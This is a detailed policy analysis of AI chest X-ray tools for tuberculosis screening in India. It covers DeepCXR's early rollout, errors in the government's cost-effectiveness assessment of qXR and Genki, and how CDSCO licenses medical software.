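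The comparison also assumes a very good radiologist. At Manipal, two radiologists caught only 56% of confirmed cases, with 80% specificity. At that accuracy, the radiologist in the model would find 84 cases. DeepCXR would find 45 more but also produce 148 more false positives. Many districts have no radiologist, so without DeepCXR their X-rays would be read days or weeks late, or not at all.

Another option is to skip the X-ray and give everyone a molecular test. In a group where 15% have tuberculosis, many people will have symptoms, and government policy already gives such patients a molecular test whatever the X-ray shows. Testing all 1,000 people at INR 960 each would cost INR 960,000, compared with about INR 677,000 for using DeepCXR and testing only those it flags. If the test caught every case, testing everyone would also find the 21 people DeepCXR misses, at an extra cost of about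 INR 13,400 each. That is modest for finding someone with an infectious and often fatal disease. In a group like this, DeepCXR makes most sense where the laboratory can't test everyone.

### Where the programme uses it

The rollout came before the published evidence. In February, Optimize IAS's *Why are States asked to use untested AI tool for TB screening?* (2025) summarised press criticism of DeepCXR for Indian civil-service exam candidates. It reported that the Central TB Division had told states to "consider utilising" the tool after an ICMR expert committee approved it, though nobody had published its sensitivity or specificity. The division reportedly gave this advice only to states that asked about AI. By then, HTAIn had assessed two commercial products, qXR and Genki, but not DeepCXR. Such an assessment is not compulsory, but the programme had waited for one before adopting Truenat,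 an Indian molecular test, and a shorter treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis.

This account is second-hand, but the publication dates support its main complaint. In March 2025 the minister said DeepCXR was already reading X-rays in eight states and union territories. The journal paper and the economic analysis both came out in 2026.

The latest official count is also eight, out of 36 states and union territories. It appears in PIB's *India Speeding Towards TB Elimination* (24 March 2026), which cites an answer in the lower house of Parliament. The answer's reference number suggests it dates from the early 2025 session, so the count was probably a year old when PIB published it, and DeepCXR may have spread since. PIB also reports more than 500 handheld X-ray units with AI and another 1,500 on their way to the states, but it does not say how many run DeepCXR.

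At least 52 do. *Telangana deploys AI-driven handheld X-ray devices to improve TB diagnosis* (Gopal, 2026) describes a trial in tribal areas of three districts in the southern state of Telangana and in parts of Hyderabad and its outskirts. A health worker X-rays patients at home with a camera-sized unit that sends the image wirelessly to a tablet. DeepCXR scores it in under a minute without an internet connection. Previously, X-rays from camps went to a district hospital for a radiologist to read, and some patients gave up before they got a result. Giving results on the spot could prevent many of these losses, a benefit that neither the journal paper's accuracy figures nor the economic model would include.

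Gopal reports that a score below 30 means the lungs are normal and "TB is clear", while a score above 70 means probable damage. Gopal does not explain what a health worker should do with a score between 30 and 70, where guidance may be most needed. "TB is clear" is also too strong a conclusion from a low score, since DeepCXR missed 21 of every 150 people with culture-confirmed disease at whatever threshold produced the economists' figures. There appears to be no published estimate of how many people with tuberculosis score below 30.

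ICMR has validated DeepCXR and, according to BioSpectrum, three Indian handheld X-ray devices, but these separate validations do not show how well the software works with the devices. The outpatient X-rays probably came mostly from hospitals' larger, fixed machines. A handheld unit in a cramped house is more likely to produce a faint or tilted image, and a tilted chest can make normal structures near the heart look enlarged, which is a known cause of false alarms in DeepCXR.

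Health workers in Telangana also use the units for monthly check-ups and show patients on the tablet how their lungs are healing. Officials told the newspaper that this helps people stay on treatment, though the article gives no figures. This is plausible, because tuberculosis drugs take months to work and patients often feel better long before they are cured. But tracking change is a different task from telling normal X-rays from abnormal ones. Some patients have permanent scars after a complete cure, and a score that stays high could worry them or their health workers needlessly.

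### ICMR's double role

ICMR's *Artificial Intelligence Tool for Screening of Pulmonary Tuberculosis and Other Lung Diseases* lists Manjula Singh, an ICMR scientist, as principal investigator and Manjeet Singh Chalga, also of ICMR, as a coordinator. Singh was an editor of the ITU document on how to test such tools, and Chalga is an author of the validation paper, which appeared in an ICMR journal. An ICMR committee reportedly approved the tool, and the minister cited ICMR's recommendation in Parliament.

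The overlap extends to the economic analysis. HTAIn is part of the Department of Health Research, which co-developed DeepCXR, and two of the analysis's eleven authors work there. Most of the others are from the institute in Gandhinagar that assessed qXR and Genki for HTAIn.

None of this is improper in itself. India has a limited number of people who understand both tuberculosis and machine learning, and many of them work for or with ICMR. Their work also includes results unfavourable to DeepCXR, which suggests they were not trying to hide its weaknesses. The ITU document sets a minimum of 95% for both sensitivity and specificity, and the tool falls far short of that standard on either set of figures. The economic analysis, with authors from the developer's parent department, reports that radiologists were far more specific than the tool.

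The conflict of interest probably did more harm by allowing the rollout to be announced before the evidence was public. ICMR had data on accuracy against culture, the evidence a tuberculosis programme most needs, but the figures became public in a conference abstract written by others, about 18 months after the minister announced the rollout. A company trying to sell software to eight states would have struggled to withhold such figures, because a buyer could refuse to pay until it saw them, but ICMR had no buyer to satisfy. Because ICMR had both built the tool and recommended it to the programme, nobody in the process had a strong reason to ask for the evidence first.

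Abhishek and colleagues use the word "independently" loosely when they write that expert committees and health technology assessment panels "independently validated" the tool's performance. An ICMR committee is not independent of ICMR, and the economists adjusted ICMR's data instead of measuring accuracy themselves. Validation by ICMR is also not a licence from CDSCO, whether or not a tool that the state builds and gives away needs one.

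### The case for a public tool

The state still has good reasons to own software like this. A company can raise its price, drop a product or change a version without much warning, whereas ICMR can keep a version fixed for as long as the programme needs it. ICMR can also let outside researchers inspect the software. It has no sales to protect, though its scientists have reputations at stake. DeepCXR also runs offline on basic hardware, so it can be used in places where a tool that sends images to a remote server would not work.

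Training on data from Indian patients, machines and hospitals could give DeepCXR an advantage, but that is an assumption until someone measures it. Products trained largely elsewhere did well in the Delhi comparison of seven products, which did not include DeepCXR.

DeepCXR is free, but a paid tool that gives fewer false positives could cost less overall. Optimize IAS gives the cost per X-ray as INR 30 for qXR and INR 22 for Genki, so a programme that chose DeepCXR over qXR would save INR 30,000 per 1,000 people, enough for 31 molecular tests at INR 960 each. In the economists' group of 1,000, a rival with a specificity four percentage points higher would avoid 34 false positives, and the molecular tests saved would be worth more than its fee.

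The Delhi study offers a cheap way to find out whether such a rival exists, because it has already matched X-rays from 1,245 adults with laboratory results. If the researchers still have the images, they could run DeepCXR on them at a threshold that ICMR had fixed beforehand. This would measure sensitivity to within about four percentage points and specificity to within about three, and would allow a comparison with qXR and Genki on the same patients. The results would apply only to clinics, so the programme would need a separate study for camps and home visits, with sputum tests for at least a random sample of the people DeepCXR does not flag. Telangana would be a sensible place for that study because health workers there already carry the tool from house to house.

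## Is it worth the money? The government's assessment of qXR and Genki

In 2023–24, before the DeepCXR analysis, Saha and colleagues assessed qXR and Genki for HTAIn and reported that both were cost-effective compared with a radiologist. Their finding that software can read an X-ray more cheaply than a radiologist is sound, but most of their other conclusions depend on a model in which about 90% of the people screened have tuberculosis. Among the adults in the Delhi comparison of seven products, the share was about a quarter.

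### The question and the data

A health technology assessment asks whether a new tool brings enough extra benefit to justify any extra cost. The usual summary is the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER):

ICER = (cost of new tool − cost of current practice) / (benefit of new tool − benefit of current practice)

If a tool costs INR 50,000 more per 1,000 people and finds 10 more cases, the ICER is INR 5,000 per extra case, and officials have to decide whether finding a case is worth that much. When the new tool is both cheaper and better, the ICER is negative, and economists say the tool "dominates". But the ICER is also negative when a tool costs more and does worse, so the sign alone doesn't show which tool is better.

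Saha and colleagues collected records of 6,281 people whose X-rays qXR had read at two public facilities in Maharashtra, and 93,486 people whose X-rays Genki had read in six districts of Tamil Nadu. For comparison, they used 2,731 people whose X-rays radiologists had read at the Maharashtra facilities before qXR was introduced. They had also hoped to include sites in Gujarat and a handheld X-ray machine called Mine2In, but did not receive the data.

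Genki therefore had no comparison group of its own. The journal version of the assessment, *Cost-effectiveness analysis of AI-assisted chest X-ray interpretation tools for TB screening* (Raval, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), describes the comparison patients as coming from "the same facilities", which can be true only for qXR.

The published model uses these records mainly for the number of people in each group and doesn't include how many of them had a positive laboratory test. To estimate accuracy, the team pooled sensitivity and specificity from six published studies and applied the results to the headcounts. They then built a decision tree, which divides people into those flagged and not flagged, splits each branch into right and wrong results, and assigns a cost to each.

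### The price of a reading

The radiologist's cost came from an earlier study by the same institute. It assumed 11 X-rays a day at five minutes each, and attributed 10% of a monthly salary of INR 197,000 to tuberculosis. Data entry and printing brought the total to INR 280,814 a year, or INR 103 for each of the 2,731 people. The online version of qXR cost INR 31, made up of INR 25 for the scan, INR 1 for the internet connection and INR 5 for printing. Genki cost INR 23.

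Saha and colleagues then took 3% off each figure, giving the published INR 100, INR 30 and INR 22. This is a misuse of discounting, which is meant for costs in future years, but it hardly affects the comparison because all three figures fall by about the same share. A larger inconsistency is that the radiologist's cost includes about INR 14 per person for a data entry operator, while neither software's cost does, even though somebody still has to enter the patient's details. Without that item the radiologist would cost INR 89, still far more than either product.

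Genki's cost per person depends heavily on how many people a site screens. Most of the cost is a fixed INR 283,108 a year for each X-ray machine, and the six Tamil Nadu centres averaged nearly 15,600 people each. At a site with only 2,731 people a year, the same equipment would cost about INR 104 per person before printing, at least as much as the radiologist. Genki becomes cheaper than the radiologist at about 2,900 X-rays a year, or roughly a dozen each working day. A busy screening van would easily exceed that, but a small rural hospital might not. qXR charges by the scan, so its price per person does not depend on volume in this way.

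The fixed cost of INR 283,108 also excludes a server package that DeepTek sells for INR 110,000 a year per machine, which tracks how accurate the software is in use and whether it is biased. At the volumes in Tamil Nadu, the package would have added only INR 7 to each reading.

### A table in which nine people in ten have tuberculosis

For qXR, Saha and colleagues report 5,113 true positives (people with tuberculosis whom the software flagged) and 554 false negatives (people with tuberculosis whom it missed). By these figures, 5,667 of 6,281 people, or 90.2%, had tuberculosis. The figures for Genki imply 84,521 cases among 93,486 people. Six centres would then account for about one in 30 of the people who fall ill with tuberculosis in India in a year.

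An annexe to the assessment shows where these numbers came from. To find how many people have the disease, an analyst should multiply the number screened by the prevalence. The annexe multiplies it by the sensitivity instead. With qXR's pooled sensitivity of 90.22%, the steps are:

- people with tuberculosis: 0.9022 × 6,281 = 5,667
- true positives: 0.9022 × 5,667 = 5,113
- people without tuberculosis: 6,281 − 5,667 = 614
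- true negatives, at the pooled specificity of 68.21%: 0.6821 × 614 = 419

These match the published counts exactly. So do the equivalent sums for Genki and the radiologists. (For true negatives the annexe gives yet another formula, which uses specificity as the prevalence, but the published counts do not follow it.)

The error makes a better test appear to have sicker patients. It also hides almost all the false positives, because hardly anyone is left without the disease to be flagged by mistake. A prevalence of 15% is more realistic for a clinic. It is close to the 15.3% that Qin, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis (TB)*, found at three centres in Dhaka, where nearly every patient had symptoms. With nothing else changed, the results for qXR become:

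| | Published | At 15% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis | 5,667 | 942 |
| True positives | 5,113 | 850 |
| False negatives | 554 | 92 |
| False positives | 195 | 1,697 |
| True negatives | 419 | 3,642 |
| Positive predictive value | 96% | 33% |

By the corrected counts, two in three people flagged would not have tuberculosis, whereas by the published counts nearly all would. The assumed prevalence of 15% is probably too high for Tamil Nadu, where teams used Genki in the field to screen people at risk. If 1% of them had the disease, the same accuracy would give about 850 true positives and 31,000 false positives.

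The journal version leaves out the counts and the formula but keeps the probabilities calculated from them. Raval and colleagues report that qXR flags 84.51% of people and that 96.33% of those flags are correct. They also put the probability that an unflagged person has tuberculosis at 56.94%. If that were true, no clinic could safely send anyone home on the basis of a low score.

The team's later analysis of DeepCXR, by Raval and colleagues, assumes a prevalence of 15% and so avoids the mistake.

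### The pooled accuracy figures

The same error affects the pooling itself. Saha and colleagues needed the number of people with tuberculosis in each source study, to give larger studies more weight. They calculated it from sensitivity for every qXR study except the Vietnamese one, although the papers report the real numbers:

| Study | People | With tuberculosis | Implied by the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
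| Nash and colleagues, Manipal | 929 | 317 | 659 |
| Qin, Sander and colleagues (2019), in *Using artificial intelligence to read chest radiographs for tuberculosis detection*, Nepal and Cameroon | 1,196 | 109 | 1,148 |
| Qin and colleagues, Dhaka | 23,954 | 3,675 | 21,606 |

The assessment contains copying mistakes too. Its pooled results for qXR include a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 48% from Nepal, but those are a senior radiologist's results. qXR's were 97% and 65% on the same X-rays. The assessment also applies the Nepalese result to all 1,196 people in that study, when only 515 of them were in Nepal.

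The pooled data for Genki include a specificity of 65.9% from the Vietnamese comparison, *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis*, but that was qXR's result. Genki's specificity was 63.2%. Saha and colleagues report the correct figure in their literature review but use the wrong one in the table of model inputs. In their introduction, they also present qXR's result from that comparison, 82% sensitivity and 65.9% specificity, as the accuracy of radiologists in Indian healthcare.

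Correcting qXR's figures makes it look slightly better on balance. With the actual patient numbers and the correct Nepalese result, four of the five studies give a pooled sensitivity of about 89% and a specificity of about 73%. The fifth, from Pakistan, reported 93% and 75%, and including it would barely change the average. The published specificity of 68% was therefore probably too low, and with the corrected figure, false positives in the Maharashtra example would fall from 1,697 to about 1,400.

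Whichever figure is used, the pooled sensitivity is less informative than it looks, because a value near 90% mostly reflects the threshold chosen in one study. Most of the patients with tuberculosis come from the Dhaka study, where the researchers had set the threshold to catch 90% of cases.

Genki's pooled figures have a more serious problem, which the published sources are not enough to correct. They combine the Vietnamese study with a Thai evaluation of 300 people that compared the software with radiologists. Because of the prevalence error, the pooled sensitivity of 90.4% comes mostly from Thailand, where Genki caught 94.5% of cases, and the pooled specificity of 66.4% comes almost entirely from Vietnam. Genki reached or nearly reached that specificity in Vietnam only at a threshold that caught 82% of cases. At a threshold that caught 95.5%, its specificity was 46.3%. There may be no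 threshold at which Genki achieves both pooled figures.

The team also found no variation between the studies beyond what chance would produce, which Raval and colleagues attribute to similar designs, populations and reference standards. This is hard to accept because the AUC of qXR was 0.81 at Manipal and 0.94 in Nepal and Cameroon, with margins of error that do not come close to overlapping. Most of the same researchers also wrote a wider review, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-assisted Chest X-ray Interpretation Tools for Screening* (Sarkar, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), which attributed 99% of the variation to real differences between studies. The review covered many other products, so it does not directly contradict the assessment, but its warning to treat pooled results cautiously applies to both.

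### Why Genki appeared to cost more

Saha and colleagues calculated an ICER of INR −9,865 for qXR, which they call cost-saving, and INR 11,287 for Genki, which they call effective but more expensive. The second result is odd because Genki was the cheapest of the three ways to read an X-ray.

The likely explanation is that each branch of the decision tree contains the total cost of reading X-rays for everyone in that branch, when it should contain the cost per person. For correctly flagged people, the entries are INR 153,921 for qXR, INR 214,441 for the radiologist and INR 1,717,425 for Genki. Genki's entry is the largest because its group had 34 times as many people as the radiologists'. If the team had collected data from fewer sites in Tamil Nadu, Genki would probably have looked like better value.

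With costs per person, a prevalence of 15% and the assessment's own accuracy figures, qXR saves INR 70,000 on reading per 1,000 people and Genki saves INR 78,000. Each also finds two or three more cases than the human readers, so both products dominate, meaning they cost less and detect more. The assessment instead reports an advantage of 0.075 "cases detected" for each product, which would be 75 per 1,000 if it means cases per person screened.

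Saha and colleagues don't define the benefit clearly. They describe the ICER variously as the cost per case detected, screened or interpreted, which are very different measures because a programme interprets many X-rays for each case it detects. They then compare the ICER with India's income per person in 2022, INR 197,440. Almost any way of reading an X-ray would meet that threshold, which economists normally apply to the cost of a year of healthy life.

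The assessment also sets a maximum price for each product, but these limits do not make sense either, and a state negotiating a contract should ignore them. It calls qXR cost-saving up to INR 400 a reading, four times the radiologist's price, even though five of the eight ICERs on its price graph are positive. It sets Genki's limit at INR 35, about a third of the radiologist's price. The two products have nearly identical accuracy figures, so their limits should not differ about elevenfold.

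### The missing laboratory tests

Saha and colleagues list "cost of confirmatory diagnosis" among the costs they collected, but none of their cost tables includes it, so the ICERs cover only the reading of X-rays. *Automated chest-radiography as a triage for Xpert testing in resource-constrained settings* includes the costs of both X-ray reading and confirmatory testing. Three specialists sent 63%, 56% and 53% of people for molecular tests, and the cost per person screened fell as fewer people were sent, from $9.66 to $8.75 and $8.43.

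Including the tests matters because AI and human readers may send very different numbers of people to the laboratory. The assessment's human readers, two Vietnamese tuberculosis clinicians, had a specificity of only 49.6%. Both read the same 1,032 X-rays, which the team counted as 2,064. Radiologists in India have been much more specific, as at Manipal (80%). In *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities*, ten India-based radiologists averaged 76% sensitivity and 82% specificity. A different AI model had 87% sensitivity and 70% specificity on the same X-rays.

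The table below applies both comparisons to 1,000 people, 150 of whom have tuberculosis. It uses INR 960 for a molecular test, the price in WHO's toolkit, and assumes that the second AI model costs as much per reading as qXR:

| | Cases flagged | False positives | Reading (INR) | Tests (INR) | Total (INR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| qXR, assessment's figures | 135 | 270 | 30,000 | 389,000 | 419,000 |
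| Human readers, assessment's figures | 133 | 428 | 100,000 | 539,000 | 639,000 |
| AI model, multi-site study | 131 | 255 | 30,000 | 370,000 | 400,000 |
| India-based radiologists, multi-site study | 114 | 153 | 100,000 | 256,000 | 356,000 |

In the first comparison, the software saves INR 220,000, much more than the saving on reading X-rays alone. In the second, it costs INR 44,000 more and finds 16 or 17 more cases, at about INR 2,700 per extra case. That is still a good use of money, but a programme that budgeted for a saving would run short of tests.

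The second result depends on how common tuberculosis is. At a prevalence of 1%, each extra case would cost about INR 41,000. The result also comes from a study in which over a third of participants had HIV, far more than in India, so the figures are only a guide.

There is good evidence that qXR itself can do better than radiologists on the same X-rays. In Dhaka, three radiologists caught 88.5% of cases with a specificity of 62.5%, using the middle of three definitions of a suspicious X-ray. At the same sensitivity, qXR's specificity was 76.7%. Saha and colleagues include this comparison in their literature review but leave the Dhaka radiologists out of their pooled data on human readers. Using them would have given a fairer comparison, based on 23,954 people, and qXR would still have performed better.

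### How officials and Qure.ai used the result

Most officials would have read the short policy brief, not the full assessment. In the brief, Saha and colleagues write that both products fall within the "acceptable cost-effectiveness range" and repeat the price limits of INR 35 and INR 410, but they leave out the limitations listed in the full assessment. They also write that 90% sensitivity and 68% specificity meet WHO's criteria, although the table next to this claim gives WHO's minimum specificity as above 70%. They may have been allowing a margin of a few points, but they don't mention one.

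Qure.ai said in a press release, *Qure.ai increases TB detection, while saving costs, shows evaluation in India* (2025), that qXR had the best overall results "compared to all other CDSCO-cleared TB AI solutions in India". The assessment compared qXR with only one other product, Genki, which had almost the same pooled accuracy and a lower price per reading. qXR's lead came from the ICERs, and so probably from the difference in group sizes.

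The headline claim about detection is also poorly supported, because the assessment did not count cases found at the sites. A second company page with nearly the same title, *Qure.ai increases TB detection while saving costs shows evaluation in India*, says that ICMR conducted the assessment, but the institute in Gandhinagar conducted it for HTAIn. A buyer could take this mistake to mean that ICMR had validated qXR.

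### The case for a rapid assessment

Saha and colleagues acknowledged many of the weaknesses. They had only partial data, relied on manufacturers for some of it, did not match the patients in the groups they compared, and considered only the health service's costs because time was short. They did not study long-term effects in depth and called for a new study of accuracy in Indian public facilities.

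Commissioning a rapid assessment was still reasonable. qXR was already in use in 25 states, and a full study with laboratory tests for everyone could have taken years, by which time the companies would have released new versions. Using accuracy figures from published studies is normal when local ones do not exist. The worst errors came from arithmetic and copying, and more time would not necessarily have prevented them. A reviewer would have quickly found the main one by adding the true positives to the false negatives and dividing by the number of people.

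The full assessment includes the formulas and the counts, so outsiders have enough detail to do that. The journal article contains less detail. Two reviewers and an editor handled it, and it appeared in December 2025 with the impossible probabilities still in it.

The institute could produce a much better estimate without new fieldwork. Genki's system can record sputum results alongside the software's scores, so the Tamil Nadu records may already show how many people the software flagged, how many of them took a test and how many tests were positive. The programme could use those counts, covering up to 93,486 people, to calculate the real cost of each case it found, including laboratory costs. The counts would not include the cases Genki missed.

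## The device licence and national health-AI policy

A company needs a device licence to sell software such as qXR or Genki in India, even if a good economic assessment has persuaded a state to buy it. The licence shows that a regulator accepted the company's application for a stated use. It does not show how many cases the software will detect at a particular screening camp or set the threshold for flagging an X-ray.

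### How software became a medical device

India's Medical Devices Rules of 2017 were issued under the Drugs and Cosmetics Act of 1940. According to MedTech Spectrum's *Software Becomes a Device* (2026), a government notification of 11 February 2020 extended both to all medical devices, including software that its maker intends for a medical purpose. Licences became compulsory in October 2022 for lower-risk devices and in October 2023 for higher-risk ones.

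Public hospitals had started using qXR well before then. A mobile van in Mumbai had it from December 2020 and a hospital from January 2021, according to Science Chronicle's *Chest X-ray interpretation using AI can detect more TB cases* (2025), a reprint of a September 2023 article. The drug regulator had cleared qXR only "a few months" before that article, when about 150 sites in 24 states were already using it. Because of the phasing, this early use was not necessarily unlawful, but public programmes relied on the software for more than two years without the regulator's clearance.

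Other products had even less oversight. Gopal (2026) reports in *AI health software now mandates government licence and clinical trials* that almost all AI diagnostic tools in private hospitals in Hyderabad and elsewhere operated in a "grey zone". Hospitals often deployed them as research or wellness tools, without standard clinical validation.

CDSCO published draft guidance on medical software on 21 October 2025 and the final text, *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software* (2026), on 21 July 2026. The guidance's examples of regulated software include computer-aided detection (CAD) programs that analyse X-rays to suggest or exclude a medical condition. A company selling tuberculosis CAD software would therefore find it hard to argue that the Rules do not apply.

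### What is law and what is guidance

CDSCO states that the document reflects current practice and is not a new regulatory control. A notice on its cover even says that it is "not meant to be used for legal or professional purposes". The Act and the Rules remain the binding law, as Conventus Law explains in its summary for companies. The main requirements divide roughly as follows:

| Requirement | Basis |
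|---|---|
| Licence to make or import software for sale or distribution | Rules |
| Four risk classes, A to D | Rules |
| Grid for choosing the class of standalone software | Guidance |
| Quality management system | Rules |
| Approval of major changes and notice of minor ones | Rules |
| Algorithm change protocol | Guidance |
| Report of a suspected unexpected serious adverse event within 15 days | Rules |
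| Monitoring for bias and falling accuracy in AI products | Guidance |

CDSCO sent the final guidance to every state licensing authority, so the officials who examine applications will probably expect companies to follow it, although a company that ignores it does not automatically break the law. These officials can also attach special conditions to a licence, which the company must meet.

### The risk class of tuberculosis software

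The class of a standalone program depends on how serious the patient's condition is and what the result is for. CDSCO combines the two in a grid:

| Condition | Treats or diagnoses | Guides the next step | Only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | D | C | B |
| Serious | C | B | A |
| Not serious | B | A | A |

CAD software is used to decide who gets a confirmatory test. That fits the middle column, which covers software that triages patients or guides the next diagnostic step. But CDSCO's description of the first column includes software used to "screen" for a disease, so a product sold for screening camps in villages might belong there instead.

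The correct row is also debatable. Tuberculosis can kill and spreads to other people, which points to "critical". But CDSCO describes a "serious" condition as one that progresses at a moderate pace and is often curable, which fits many tuberculosis patients. The four possible combinations give Class D, C, C and B, so Class C is the most natural choice.

Who uses the software can raise its class. If non-clinical users work in a "serious" situation without specialist support, CDSCO may treat the situation as "critical". A health worker with no medical qualification who acts on a score in a patient's home could be such a user. If several of the Rules' criteria apply to one product, the strictest one determines its class.

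Companies can also consult a list of software that the regulator has already classified. One version, CDSCO's *Classification of Medical Devices Pertaining to Software*, has 60 entries and none for tuberculosis. The closest entry, chest X-ray CAD that helps radiologists find possible nodules, is in Class B, as is software that processes data from chest X-ray machines used in public health screening. An applicant may follow the class of a listed product with a similar use, so a tuberculosis company could ask for Class B even though the grid suggests C. But the nodule entry is a poor match because it assumes that a radiologist reviews the X-ray, while many programmes buy the software because they have no radiologist.

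A January 2026 notice put AI software that detects or diagnoses cancer on X-rays and other scans in Class C, according to Saha (2026) in *AI-based cancer diagnostic software to come under Centre's regulatory oversight*. The notice was not about tuberculosis, but it strengthened the case for Class C because some chest X-ray products check for signs of both diseases.

State authorities license Class A and B software made in India, while the central authority licenses Classes C and D and all imports. A Class B product made in India could therefore go into use across the country after one state's officials had reviewed it. MedTech Spectrum points out that two products with nearly identical code can end up in different classes because their makers describe the intended use differently. CDSCO makes the final decision on the class.

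The government also wants these decisions made faster. Draft amendments reported in *Streamlined Licensing for Medical Devices Proposed* (2026) would cut the time limit for a manufacturing licence from 140 to 115 days for Class B devices, and from 105 to 90 days for Classes C and D.

### The evidence a company must provide

A company follows one of two routes, depending on whether CDSCO has already approved a similar product, known as a predicate. If it has not, the software counts as an investigational device, and the company needs permission to run a clinical investigation, then permission to make or import the device, and finally a commercial licence. CDSCO can waive the investigation if it is satisfied with the existing safety and performance data and sees no reason to expect different results in Indian patients.

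If there is a predicate, the company fills in a table comparing the two products' intended use, risk class, type of algorithm, inputs, outputs, users and setting. It must justify any differences scientifically. The table also has a row for sensitivity, specificity and other performance measures, but CDSCO asks for these only "if available". The first licensed tuberculosis product can make the route easier for later ones, but the seven-country comparison showed that products with similar design and purpose can differ in accuracy.

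On either route, the company should provide clinical evidence that the software's output corresponds to the condition it is meant to detect, that the software produces this output reliably from the images it receives, and that the result is clinically useful for the stated purpose. Acceptable sources include clinical studies, published data, literature reviews and guidelines from professional societies.

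AI companies must also disclose what data they used for training and testing, including where the patients came from and their demographic mix. They must provide evidence on bias and on how well the software works across Indian sub-populations. A company that trained or validated its model abroad has to justify using it in India.

Under the July guidance, foreign evidence "may be supplemented" with validation in representative Indian populations. This is weaker than the rule Gopal had reported in January, which would have made Indian validation mandatory. A company with good foreign data could now argue that a justification is enough, without a new Indian study.

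The guidance's biggest gap for tuberculosis is its lack of a minimum accuracy, sample size or reference standard for the disease. This is understandable in a document that also covers pacemakers and insulin pumps, but it leaves the assessor to judge whether agreement with radiologists is enough or whether a company needs laboratory results. WHO's draft prequalification specification rules out relying on radiologists alone.

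In August 2026 the government proposed amending the Rules to add the European Union to the jurisdictions whose approval can support a waiver of clinical investigation, according to Prokerala's *Govt proposes amendments to speed market access for eligible medical devices* (2026). The change could bring good products to India sooner, but it could also reduce the amount of Indian evidence. This is a risk for CAD software because tuberculosis is much rarer in most of Europe, so a European approval may be weak evidence of accuracy in an Indian camp.

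### What qXR's licence proves

A state has good reasons to insist that qXR have a valid licence. A licence allows Qure.ai to sell qXR in India for the use described in the licence. The state can also hold the company to the duties that come with it, such as reporting serious harm and getting approval for major changes.

The licence does not establish that qXR meets WHO's accuracy targets, is more accurate than Genki or is worth its price. It also does not show that the default threshold suits a particular district. The Bihar study, *Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs*, says that users should ideally calibrate the threshold on site before routine use.

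There appears to be no public record of qXR's licence number, risk class or licensed version. The missing version matters because the regulator cleared qXR around mid-2023 and researchers have since tested version 4. *Evaluating the Usefulness of Artificial Intelligence-based Chest X-Ray Screening*, a study in Chhattisgarh, describes version 3 as cleared for screening and triage of tuberculosis patients but does not name the regulator. The same details also appear to be missing for Genki, which DeepTek's *AI powered TB Screening solution* lists simply as "CDSCO Approved".

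Under the guidance, the software's label should show the version, the licence or registration number and the intended use. Software without packaging can show these on screen. CDSCO also runs an online database of licensed devices. A district tuberculosis officer could check the software on the laptop against the label and the database in a few minutes.

According to the Bihar study, qXR can read X-rays of patients aged six and over, but WHO recommends CAD software only from age 15. The intended use in the Indian licence might include ages for which WHO does not recommend the software, or it might be narrower than the company's description of its product.

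Officers should also check the licensing of software preinstalled on a handheld X-ray machine's laptop. Software that controls a machine can share the machine's licence, but software sold separately needs its own. CAD software reads the finished image and does not operate the machine, so the machine's licence probably does not cover it unless the licence says so.

### How an update should work

CDSCO suggests that companies write an algorithm change protocol, a plan for changing the software without making it less safe or altering its purpose. It has five parts:

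1. **Data.** The company explains how it will collect new data, check their quality and manage the risks. For tuberculosis, it should say whether the new X-rays come with laboratory results.
2. **Performance.** It names the measures it will use, the targets, the statistical methods and how often it will check. A target might be at least 90% sensitivity in each sex.
3. **Retraining.** If the company plans to retrain the model, it states why, how it will do so and how it will test the result. It also considers whether retraining could affect the intended use.
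4. **Release.** It describes what triggers an update, how it will test and number the new version, and how it will tell users.
5. **Rollback.** It sets out when it will go back to the old version, how it will restore it and how it will inform users.

The Lunit update that raised scores and made the old threshold unsuitable shows why a protocol for software updates would be useful. A good protocol would require the company to run both versions on the same X-rays before release and give users a new threshold. If a laboratory still received far too many samples, the programme could return to the old version while the company investigated.

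However, CDSCO says only that companies "may" write a protocol where one is applicable. Even for a change the protocol covers, the company must ask for approval if the change is major and notify the authority if it is minor. The United States gives companies more freedom by letting them make the changes described in a "predetermined change control plan" without a new application each time. Its regulator cleared Qure.ai's qXR-Detect with such a plan, according to *Qure.ai nets six new indications cleared by the FDA*. India's approach gives officials another chance to catch a bad update, but it could also delay improvements.

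The line between major and minor changes matters especially for CAD software. A new version is a major change if it affects the intended use, safety or effectiveness. Bug fixes that affect none of these and "performance re-tuning within validated ranges" are minor changes. A company could regard an update like Lunit's as minor because the new version ranks X-rays just as well. But the same update would be a major change for a camp that keeps its old threshold, because the software would flag many more people without tuberculosis.

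It would help if CDSCO stated that any update that shifts the distribution of scores counts as major unless the company also supplies a new threshold. States would still need to hear about updates directly, because the formal notice of a change goes to the licensing authority and the plan for informing users is part of the optional protocol.

### Duties after the software is on sale

Once a product is in use, the licence holder must watch for harm to patients, loss of effectiveness and security problems. CDSCO expects a surveillance plan that matches the product's risk class. The licence holder should collect complaints, track software patches and, for AI products, look for bias and drift (a gradual change in performance). It should also gather evidence from Indian health services and assess performance in relevant patient groups.

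If the company learns of a suspected unexpected serious adverse event, it has 15 days to report the event and what it has done about it. If it has reason to believe the software may be unsafe, it must tell the authority immediately. CDSCO counts wrong results as unsafe if they harm a patient's health, even indirectly. The company may then have to correct the software or recall it, which can mean uninstalling it from some or all computers. Products approved after a clinical investigation also require periodic safety reports.

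These duties work best for obvious failures, such as a program that mixes up two patients' results, and are much less likely to reveal missed tuberculosis. A product with 90% sensitivity misses one case in ten when it is working normally, so a single missed case does not prove a malfunction. If sensitivity fell to 80% in a population with 600 cases, the software would miss 120 instead of 60, but none of the extra 60 would look different from an ordinary miss.

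Only laboratory results from people the software did not flag could reveal the fall. The programme usually doesn't collect these results, and any it does have are in its own records. The law thus makes the company responsible for monitoring that it cannot do properly without the state's data. A programme that never shares laboratory results will find it hard to blame the company for failing to notice a problem.

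### Does DeepCXR need a licence?

The Rules define a medical device by what its maker intends it to do, regardless of whether it is free or publicly owned. ICMR built DeepCXR to find signs of tuberculosis and other lung diseases on X-rays, which is a medical purpose. CDSCO's guidance contains no exemption for state-built software.

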